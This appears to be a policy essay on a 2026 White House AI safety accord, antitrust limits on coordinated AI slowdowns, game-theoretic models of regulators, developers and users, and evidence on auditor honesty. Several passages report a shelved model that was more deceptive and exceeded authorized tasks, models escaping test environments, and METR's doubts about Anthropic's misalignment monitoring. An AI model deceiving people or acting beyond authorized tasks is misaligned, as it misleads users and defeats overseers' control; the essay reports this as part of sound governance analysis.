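*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and the company fixes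 any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from these teams and auditors and make sure the company acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

Zuckerberg seems to have been the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he was talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support for it among the other guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text before the companies agreed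 to it over lunch at the White House. The companies therefore largely wrote their own obligations in about a week.

More than 30 people sat at the table, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), but only six company leaders signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence from the signatories matters because the company develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the 2023 commitments and scored well above Nvidia in the study by Wang and colleagues, so not signing this deal doesn't necessarily mean a company is less careful.

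The accord is less than 400 words long and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Musk described it as "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

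Public opinion gives Barbry's second point some support. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The threat of regulation was weaker. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, although the accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time. A company that doesn't expect to be regulated has less reason to fear the consequences of breaking its commitments.

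The accord is also a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down, while Trump saw AI as a race with China in which there was no "second place". Both could sign the accord because it doesn't address the speed of AI development. It is also less demanding than the Seoul commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made in 2024, because it doesn't define a level of danger at which a company must stop.

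On 3 December, the companies met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has committed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
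| Adopt minimum standards for its controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold a meeting for the board's review, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five dates is a deadline for publishing the auditor's findings. Much will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

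### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI gave up more in 2026 than any of these dates requires. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, raised concerns about the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved resources towards safety. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent.

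In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

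This is probably the clearest case of a company's own standard stopping a frontier model. A planned release is worth a lot of money, and OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to wait. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since customers would not want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and it was under close scrutiny after the break-in. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the tests itself.

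The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. The example is useful because the loss was measured, but the loss was small, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

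Moonshot held back without having signed the Seoul commitments, while the three Chinese companies that had signed them had not published their frameworks by late 2025. One example can't tell us much, but it shows that when a company that has signed a pledge holds back, the pledge isn't necessarily the reason. Companies may also hold back because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, or because they believe a capability is dangerous.

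It is even harder to tell whether such measures make a model safe. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

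METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Anthropic's favour, METR was able to examine this material and publish an unflattering opinion. But a claim of low risk that rests on the models' limited capability will stop being true as they improve, even if the company keeps every promise about its controls.

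Outsiders sometimes cannot easily tell whether a company's safety team exists, and when they can't, they are unlikely to know whether it can stop a release. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

These cases suggest that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage to be cautious, at least when the danger is recent and the delay is short. They are not evidence that it would accept a long delay while a rival took its customers. The pledges to pause if others do remain untested because the other companies have not paused.

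### What would show that a pledge changed behavior?

A pledge changes behavior only if a company does something it would not otherwise have done. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to, so the accord cannot be credited with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised earlier in September to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before the signing. That same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

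Scores on the 2023 commitments can mislead readers about how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. But both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed. If signatories rose from 60 to 69 percent after a pledge, while similar companies that hadn't signed rose from 50 to 57, the pledge would account for only about 2 percentage points of the signatories' 9-point gain.

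The accord allows a better comparison, because Microsoft and Amazon attended the same lunch and did not sign. Researchers could compare them with the six signatories, preferably using a record of what each company was doing before 29 September. Nvidia and Meta would be especially informative, because before the accord neither had publicly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. The end-of-year deadline also helps, because companies have no obvious business reason to hire safety auditors in the same few weeks. If Nvidia and Meta both hire auditors in December while Microsoft and Amazon do not, the accord was probably part of the reason.

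Hiring an auditor is still cheap for companies of this size. A company would give much stronger evidence that pledges hold if it delayed a valuable model because an auditor found a serious problem, while a rival was free to release its own. The company would need to name the commitment it was following, and an outsider would need to confirm the problem. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came close to this, but the public has only OpenAI's statement and press reports about the tests.

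The commitment must also stay the same long enough to matter. A company can lower its standard one month, meet it the next, and technically keep its word. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it. Current rules in California and the EU require companies to explain their revisions, but a general description is enough to comply. Wang and colleagues suggest that, about six months after making a pledge, companies also publish what they have done for each commitment. Such a report would be most useful if it separated new measures from existing ones.

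A breach could be as informative as compliance. If one of the six companies reaches 31 December without an auditor, the others can criticize it publicly or quietly miss their own deadlines. On Bicchieri's account, a real norm would produce disapproval. If nobody objects, the companies will learn that they can ignore the January dates as well.

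## May competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

The White House accord commits six companies to meet regularly and develop common safety standards, which US competition law probably allows. An agreement to slow down would be much riskier legally. If three bakers agree to bake less bread, its price rises and each can earn more from fewer loaves. Similarly, three developers that agree to delay their next models avoid the expense of keeping up with each other, while their subscribers keep paying for older models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the developers want safety or less competition, and even a good motive may not protect the developers in an American court.

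### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking why the parties made them or how much harm they did. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition.

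Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". As Felstead explains, the Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better results, so courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He sees some room to argue that frontier AI is different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never dealt with the developers. But a court would have to go beyond existing precedent to accept that argument.

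### Three developers agree to stop for six months

Suppose three developers sign a contract not to train any model above a set capability for six months. Anyone who sues them must first prove that they made an agreement, and the contract is proof. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that there would be little legal risk if each developer had decided on its own to stop, even under public pressure.

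The court would decide whether the contract limits output. The developers could argue that they still sell their existing models to anyone who wants them, and that judges have no experience with such pauses. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to condemn an agreement outright because judges lacked such experience, or because rivals could not offer the product at all without common rules, as in college sports. Felstead still sees a considerable risk of outright condemnation.

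If the court did weigh the effects, it would ask how much competition remained. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five, customers would have only two whose models were still advancing. The developers would need to show that their agreement benefited competition. Claiming that competition was making them careless would be very close to the engineers' losing argument. They might do better to argue that customers cannot judge safety for themselves, so time spent fixing a known fault makes the product worth more.

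Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their loss. If 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, they pay $1.2 billion over a six-month pause. If the pause makes their subscriptions worth 5 percent less than they would otherwise have been, they lose $60 million, and the developers would owe them $180 million. Companies of this size could afford that, but they would also face years of litigation, possible suits by state attorneys general, and a court order that could end the pause. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges.

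The table compares this contract with other things the same three developers might do.

| What the developers do | Probable position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each pauses by its own decision | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They contract with each other to pause | High risk of outright condemnation |
| Each hires the same auditor, and one failed test stops all three | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
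| They share reports of safety incidents | Low risk if the reports omit prices and release plans |
| They agree on a testing standard | Low risk if they do not use it to shut out rivals |
| They jointly ask Congress to require a pause | Lawful |
| They obey a law that requires a pause | Lawful |

Sharing incident reports is easier to defend legally than a pause because it need not restrict what anyone sells. OpenAI could tell its rivals how its models escaped their test environment, and the rivals could close the same hole and keep competing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already runs a voluntary scheme for sharing information. The danger is that reports may reveal commercial details, such as that a rival's next model is six months away, which would tell a developer that it need not hurry its own.

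A testing standard also leaves each developer free to decide what to release. Courts judge the work of standards organisations under the rule of reason, but a standard becomes more like the six-month contract if the developers also promise to withhold any model that fails.

Joint lobbying has the strongest protection. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, unless the request is a sham. The three developers could therefore ask Congress to impose the six-month pause that they could not safely agree to among themselves.

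### Is the legal risk real or an excuse?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic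 and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the executives knew they were taking a legal risk. Using the request this way could discourage other developers from openly asking for permission.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. Levine (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they concede the effect has not yet reached any product. They may also struggle to prove an agreement on speed, because Altman promised to admit evaluators but accepted no limit, and the companies have since released stronger models. None of the four defendants had responded to the complaint by 3 October, and the first case conference is due on 23 December.

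Some critics think the companies exaggerate the legal problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues more mildly that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies' conduct supports him. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models without an exemption, although they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have kept to public models because they feared regulators.

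Each side seems right about a different kind of cooperation. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for not sharing incident reports, since Felstead himself thinks most safety cooperation would survive a challenge, but it is a good reason not to sign a joint pause if a developer's lawyers advise against it. *Buist* may well fail, but it shows how quickly customers will sue over even a loose public understanding.

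### Routes to protection

The quickest route is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm. A research venture qualified if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it, so a project by three of five frontier developers would not have qualified, leaving only two competitors. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain (Justice Department, 2026).

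Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would be valuable evidence of good faith, but neither letters nor guidelines stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and a new administration can take a different position.

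The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government of their venture pay only actual damages if they lose, which would mean $60 million instead of $180 million in the example above. Joint design of safety tests would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a process that is open, limited in time and subject to review.

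Congress could instead write a new exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI, which Felstead supports. The bill would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". That wording plainly covers incident reports, but a promise to stop training is not obviously information or assistance. Even this bill might therefore not protect the six-month contract.

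An order from the government would solve the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Officials' approval is not enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees knew of it and tacitly approved. President Trump's praise for the accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

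### Europe

EU law reaches a similar result under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect and specifically mentions those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had not fixed any prices. The Commission did not object to their agreement on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid, which suggests that it would tolerate a common AI test more readily than an agreed limit on the pace of development.

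Article 101 allows an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that a pause to fix a dangerous fault promotes progress. But the EU's special rules for joint research would help little, since their stated aims include "a quicker launch" of new products. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined the pause.

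### What enforcers have said in 2026

US officials have been friendlier to cooperation in general than to an AI exemption. In the spring Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that replacing the old guidelines was "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). But Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing. Attorneys general from 11 states responded to the inquiry with their own priorities, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), so companies need to consider state as well as federal enforcement.

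The tone hardened after Amodei's essay. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. This was his personal opinion, and he is not against guidance in principle, since he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Later that month, another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

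By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### What a broad exemption could shelter

Independent experts share some of this suspicion. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust specialists about agreements to slow AI. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

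In *Allied Tube*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited new members to a fire-safety association so they would vote to keep plastic conduit, a cheaper rival, out of its model code. AI developers could likewise write a test that suits their own models and that a newcomer cannot afford to pass.

An antitrust exemption for anything done in the name of safety could also cover price-fixing and dividing up customers. Felstead imagines developers promising not to undercut each other so that all can afford safety research, or agreeing that one will serve businesses and another consumers. Such an exemption also might not make AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sometimes profit from taking turns at risky development, and a broad exemption would let them agree to do so.

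Safeguards can reduce these dangers. The three developers could replace their six-month contract with Alaga and Schuett's test-based pause, which would use a published test for a named danger. If one developer's model failed, an outside auditor would tell the other two only that they must stop similar work. The pause would end after, say, 60 days unless a government agency renewed it. The contract would be public and bar the developers from discussing prices, customers or release dates. Congress could limit damages to actual losses instead of abolishing them, and the agencies could keep the power to ask a court to end the arrangement, as the Law Reform Institute proposes.

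The contract would bind only the developers that signed it, which protects customers and newcomers from a cartel. But a developer that hadn't signed could also keep training the kind of model that had just failed the test, and only a law could prevent that.

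## Who keeps developers, auditors and regulators honest?

A law against training a dangerous model works only if somebody enforces it, and an outside auditor is useful only if it reports what it finds. But regulators may not want to spend the money and staff time that enforcement takes, and an auditor that criticizes its client may lose the client. Game theorists have studied when regulators would choose to enforce rules on AI. There is better evidence on auditors, from a randomized trial that changed how factories in India got their pollution audits.

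### A game with users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model repeated meetings between one user, one developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to adopt an AI product, which counts as trusting it. The developer decides whether to follow safety rules, at an extra cost of 0.5, and the regulator decides whether to enforce them, also at a cost of 0.5. If the user adopts the product, the developer earns 4 from the sale and the regulator gets 4 in funding, for example from a tax on sales. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5 and spends another 0.5 doing so.

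The table gives each player's payoff when the user adopts the product. The values come from the paper's simulations, except the user's loss of 0.4 from an unsafe product, which is an illustration.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

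A user who refuses the product gets 0. The developer and the regulator then earn nothing, and each still loses 0.5 if it paid for safety or enforcement.

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players work out their best strategy. Instead, they copy others of their own kind who are doing better, so successful strategies spread. The replicator equation describes how fast this happens. If *y* is the share of developers who build safely, then

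rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*) × (payoff from safe − payoff from unsafe).

The factor *y*(1 − *y*) is small when *y* is close to 0, because there is almost nobody to copy, and when *y* is close to 1, because almost nobody is left to switch.

Suppose 80 percent of users trust, 30 percent of developers build safely and 60 percent of regulators enforce. An unsafe developer meets both a trusting user and an enforcing regulator 48 percent of the time, so it can expect to pay 0.72 in fines, while safety would cost it 0.5. Building safely is therefore better by 0.22, and the share of safe developers grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.046 per unit of time. After a tenth of a unit, that share is about 30.5 percent.

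Enforcement declines faster than safe development grows. Enforcing leaves a regulator 0.78 worse off on average, so over the same period the share of regulators who enforce falls from 60 to about 58 percent. If trust stays at 80 percent, developers start to abandon safety once fewer than 42 percent of regulators enforce.

Harsher fines do not solve this. With a fine ten times as large, developers would do better by building safely even if only about 4 percent of regulators enforced the rules. But enforcement would eventually fall below that level too, because a lax regulator keeps its funding and saves the expense of enforcing. In the long run, every regulator is lax and every developer is unsafe. Users then avoid the products if they are harmful and adopt them if they are still of some use.

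### Why users need to be choosy

A government could try to fix this by rewarding regulators that catch unsafe developers. If the reward is 2 and all users trust AI, regulators do better by enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. But when developers improve, regulators have fewer of them to catch, so they stop enforcing and developers become unsafe again. The share of developers who build safely keeps cycling around two thirds, and the share of regulators who enforce around one third. In simulations of finite populations, Alalawi and colleagues found that even this partial success required unsafe AI to benefit users somewhat. If it harmed them, they never came to trust AI.

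Their other remedy is for users to adopt a product only if its regulator has a good reputation, so that a lax regulator loses its funding. In the earlier example, if 80 percent of users follow this rule, enforcing goes from 0.78 worse than laxity to 2.42 better. Enforcing remains better than laxity even when every developer is safe, so the cycle disappears.

This works only if enforcement costs less than the funding it protects. When the researchers raised the cost from 0.5 to 5, a regulator lost money by enforcing even if every user adopted AI, and conditional trust no longer produced safe development. If unsafe AI was somewhat useful, conditional trust even reduced adoption, because users turned down products that would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, since evaluators need a lot of computing power and compete with developers for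 the same experts. They suggest public investment in government evaluators and subsidies for promising private ones.

The result also depends on how regulators are funded. A regulator with a fixed budget loses no money when users leave, while one funded by a sales tax does. But the tax also gives a regulator a reason to hide its failures, since in practice it only needs to look strict. The model also assumes that there are many regulators and that they copy the most successful among them. That could describe a market of private audit firms, which the paper is partly meant to cover, but it doesn't fit a country with a single AI regulator well.

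### When checking is expensive

In the model above, users learn a regulator's reputation for free. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), checking is costly and users can deal with the same developer repeatedly. The paper defines trust as checking less often. The regulator is not a player, and an unsafe developer pays a fixed fine whenever somebody uses its product.

The table gives average payoffs per round over ten rounds, using the paper's formulas with a fine of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2 per check. Safety again costs the developer 0.5, and an unsafe product costs its user 0.8.

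| User's strategy | User, if developer is safe | User, if developer is unsafe | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Checks every round and stops using an unsafe product | 3.8 | −0.28 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Does the same, but checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds | 3.9 | −0.28 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

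A developer earns more by being unsafe if its users never check, but being unsafe loses it nearly everything if they all do. If users who don't check always adopt, safe development pays better as long as more than about 11 percent of users check.

Each user would rather leave the checking to others. When developers are safe, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4, while a careful one gets at most 3.9. As more users stop checking, developers can gain by cutting corners on safety. In simulations with the same small fine, products were safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, safety and vigilance rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced the payoff by 1, a quarter of the benefit from a round's use, developers became unsafe and users stopped using the product.

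Safe development persisted at higher checking costs when users learned by trial and error instead of by copying each other. With frequent experimentation, 56 percent of developers were still safe when a check cost 2, because a few users kept checking even when it did not seem worthwhile, and that was enough to keep those developers safe.

In Bashir and colleagues' model, a fine larger than the cost of safety makes safe, widely used products a stable outcome even if nobody checks them. The model assumes that the developer always pays the fine, but lax regulators in Alalawi's model fail to ensure this. Neither model combines costly checking with regulators who may be lax, although users of frontier AI probably face both.

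### Can the media do the checking?

Most people learn about AI companies from journalists and other commentators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds them as a fourth group whose recommendations users can follow. If commentators always investigate developers and report accurately, an unsafe developer sells nothing while a safe one earns 3.5, so developers build safely even if regulators do nothing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the results resemble those of conditional trust and again get worse when enforcement is expensive.

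Commentators also need a reason to investigate. Suppose a correct recommendation gains a commentator 1 point of reputation, a wrong one loses 1 point, and investigating takes effort equivalent to 0.5 points. A commentator who guesses is wrong half the time and gains nothing on average. Investigating is then worthwhile only if more than half of users follow recommendations. If it takes effort equivalent to 5 points, it isn't worthwhile even if every user follows them. When Balabanova and colleagues set low rewards for accuracy and low penalties for error, factual reporting collapsed.

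This makes the media a better check on some things than others. A reporter can find out fairly easily whether a company has published its safety framework, but testing a frontier model for dangerous behavior takes money and access. Commentators in the model gain only from being right, but real ones may depend on developers for interviews or advertising, and readers may never find out whether a reassuring article was correct.

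In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, developer and regulator, using GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old. In single-round games, conditional trust made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and cooperative. It had the opposite effect on the Mistral agents, which mostly refused the product, built unsafely and regulated laxly, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so.

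Both models faced the same payoffs, so the difference must come from the models, as in the experimental races. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence against conditional trust among people.

### Could ordinary users play this role?

None of these papers measures whether real users can judge a regulator or act on their judgement, and there are reasons to doubt both. When disasters are rare, a good regulator looks much like a lax one until a disaster happens. Even METR was unsure of Anthropic's methods after seeing unpublished material, and someone choosing a chatbot has far less information.

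Users do not need perfect information if enforcement is cheap. Suppose everyone follows commentators who sometimes mistake a lax regulator for a good one, and just as often make the opposite mistake. With safe developers and funding of 4, the formulas of Balabanova and colleagues imply that enforcement pays if

4 × (1 − 2 × error rate) > cost of enforcement.

Commentators can be wrong almost 44 percent of the time when enforcement costs 0.5, but only 12.5 percent of the time when it costs 3. Users therefore need the most accurate information where enforcement is most expensive, as it probably is for frontier AI.

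Many people also cannot refuse to use AI. An employee whose company has adopted an AI system, or a pupil whose school requires one, will keep using it whatever they think of the regulator. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, a lax regulator would keep the funding that comes from these users. With safe developers and an enforcement cost of 0.5, at least 12.5 percent of all users would have to be able and willing to leave to make enforcement worthwhile for the regulator. At a cost of 3, that share rises to 75 percent.

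Treating the employer or the school as the user may be more realistic. A large buyer can hire experts and demand an audit report before it signs a contract, and losing that buyer would hurt a developer much more than losing one subscriber. But the buyer may care more about price than about the people who have to use the system.

More seriously, the harm may fall on people who neither use nor buy the model. If a model is useful to its owner but helps somebody else attack a hospital's computers, the owner has little reason to give it up. This resembles the outcome in which Bashir and colleagues find that unsafe AI stays in wide use, because it still benefits its users and the fine is smaller than the cost of safety. Choosy users cannot fix that, so somebody has to impose a fine larger than the cost of safety.

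### When a company hires its own auditor

Governments and buyers often rely on private auditors instead of inspecting companies themselves. Usually the company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to write a favorable report. A company can shop around for a lenient auditor, so an audit firm may win business by becoming known for leniency. If the firm has decided what to report before the audit starts, it can also skip the measurements and charge less.

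In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements.

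The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose 233 at random, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors.

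To compare the two groups, the researchers also had the colleges repeat some of the readings at factories that hired their own auditors. The second and third rows of the table give the share of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, that were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Factory hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with independent checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
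| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93 percent of particle readings were within the limit, but independent checks found that 59 percent were above it. The auditors seem to have preferred figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without attracting attention.

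Assigning auditors and checking their work removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked in both groups of the trial at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned that firm. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new incentives rather than from choosing more honest firms.

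The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that factories slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator kept its severe penalties mostly for extreme breaches. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

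The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them, and independent checks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward leniency with repeat business.

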